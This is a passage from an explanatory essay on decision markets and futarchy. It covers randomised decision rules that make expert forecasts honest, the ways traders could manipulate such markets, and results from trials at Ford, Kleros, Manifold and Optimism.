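A 5% chance of hiring developer B does little by itself to discourage the expert from lying about B. Dividing the expert's score by that probability makes lying unprofitable, because the false forecast for B counts 20 times as much if the manager hires B.

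The same payments would correct the coin price. Suppose the market flips the lower-priced coin 5% of the time. With ordinary refunds and payouts, B would still be worth about 96 cents once the announcement was certain to guide the choice. If the rare flips count 20 times as much, a buyer who pays x dollars for B makes an average profit of 0.59(1 − x) − 0.41x, which is zero at a price of 59 cents.

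With honest forecasts, 5% of the time the manager hires someone with a 70% chance of finishing on time instead of 80%, which lowers the overall chance by only half a percentage point. But the payments become large. If he hires A by chance, the expert gets $1,400 if A finishes on time and owes $2,600 if A doesn't. If the chance of hiring A were 1% instead of 5%, those amounts would be five times as big. Chen and colleagues prove that the decision-maker's worst possible loss grows without limit as that chance approaches zero.

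Another difficulty is that the manager must sometimes hire the slower developer for the sake of the market, and Chen and colleagues say it is "simply not credible" that a manager would. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't have to know the exact probabilities, but they must trust that every action has a chance of being chosen. The theorem also assumes that experts are indifferent to risk, consider one forecast at a time and have no personal interest in which action is chosen.

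Some designs avoid random decisions by changing what experts forecast or when they report. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes paying experts to forecast a proxy for each action's outcome that can be observed whichever action is taken. This works only as well as the proxy tracks the real outcome. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), experts report at the same time, without seeing each other's forecasts. Under certain conditions, this leaves each expert uncertain enough about the decision to have a reason to forecast every option honestly.

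### Letting the bets count only in a lottery

Dynomight's 2022 post describes a simpler use of chance. The organisation rolls a 20-sided die. If the roll is 1 to 19, it refunds all bets and decides however it likes, including by following the prices. If the roll is 20, the bets count and the organisation flips a coin to choose the action. Since bets pay out only after a coin flip, traders have to forecast the outcome of each action when it is chosen at random. At the employment office, the prices should be 52.5 and 47.5 cents instead of 63 and 37.

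The organisation takes the lower-priced action only 2.5% of the time, but traders tie up their money in bets that are cancelled 95% of the time, so they have little reason to study the question unless the organisation subsidises the market or raises the stakes.

Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that an organisation would otherwise have accepted, because skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. He says this should give good estimates of what happens without the change, though estimates of what happens with it could still be biased. For a proposal close to the threshold, even the estimates without the change are doubtful. Most of its possible rejections would not be random, so the price conditional on rejection would still reflect why traders turned against it. Letting bets count only after a random rejection would fix this.

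Settling bets rarely also makes manipulation cheaper. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a bad contractor who bids up his own market. The bets count 1% of the time, and a coin flip then decides whether he gets the contract. The rest of the time, officials follow the prices 80% of the time. He loses his stake only if the bets count and the coin flip picks him, so he could afford to risk about 160 times what the contract is worth to him. Larger payments for rare events would raise the cost of false bids, but honest traders would also need more money.

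Manipulation can be profitable even without randomisation. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* gives the example of a consultant who asks an organisation for $1 million for useless work. To win approval, he has to keep the price conditional on approval 4 cents above its fair value. If other traders sell him 10 million contracts, this costs him $400,000, but he still makes $600,000. The paper concludes that people would have to screen proposals before trading starts, which would give the screeners much of the power the market was supposed to have.

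### The record so far

Ford ran conditional markets in the mid-2000s on which car features would interest customers if the company tested them. According to *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, which quotes Cowgill and Zitzewitz's study of the markets, features with low and middling prices did much worse than those prices implied. The post conjectures that traders expected Ford to test a feature only if it had some merit. Ford told the researchers that it never showed some of the features to customers, so the data may be wrong.

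A small trial by the blockchain arbitration project Kleros shows more directly how selection can affect conditional forecasts. Traders forecast how much its co-founder Clément Lesaege would like certain films if he watched them. He watched five and rated four of them between 23 and 37. The fifth, *Demolition Man*, was the only one he had picked himself. Its market closed at 61 and he rated it 76, the closest match between forecast and rating of the five. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* notes that he is more likely to watch films he expects to enjoy, so traders had reason to bid more for a film conditional on his watching it.

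Manifold's users also played rock-paper-scissors through a decision market, with one contract for each move, and beat their opponent 4–3. Choosing moves at random would win such a match half the time, so the result is weak evidence.

Markets can also forecast randomised trials, which avoids the selection problem. One blogger opened Manifold markets on the results of planned self-experiments, then ran two of the experiments, one on vitamin D₃ and one on the Pomodoro method of working in timed blocks. The markets did about as well as a forecaster who gives a 72% chance to what actually happens. This is better than guessing, but two results are too few to show that such markets are reliable, and neither experiment tested whether a market could pick the best of several actions.

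In 2025, Optimism, an organisation that runs a blockchain network, compared markets' choices with a committee's. According to its *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, play-money markets and the usual Grants Council each selected five projects for grants of 100,000 of its OP tokens. The grants were meant to increase the value of the assets that users had deposited on Optimism's group of networks. According to a forum reply to the findings, the markets predicted an increase of about $239 million, and the actual increase was about $31 million, or 13% of the predicted amount. Changes in asset prices and exchange rates may account for some of that growth, according to the same reply.

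The markets may have chosen well even though their forecasts were much too high. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found that, after about three months, deposits had grown more in the projects the markets chose than in those the council chose. But the projects' earlier growth seemed to explain the apparent benefit of a grant, so the markets may have picked projects that were going to grow anyway. According to the analysis, there were also few projects, and grants to some may have affected others.

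The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the council either. According to feedback in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, the council had to rank the projects without knowing how they planned to use the money, which is what it normally evaluates. Optimism could have learned more about the effect of the grants by awarding some of them by lottery, but with only 23 candidates the estimate would have been very imprecise.
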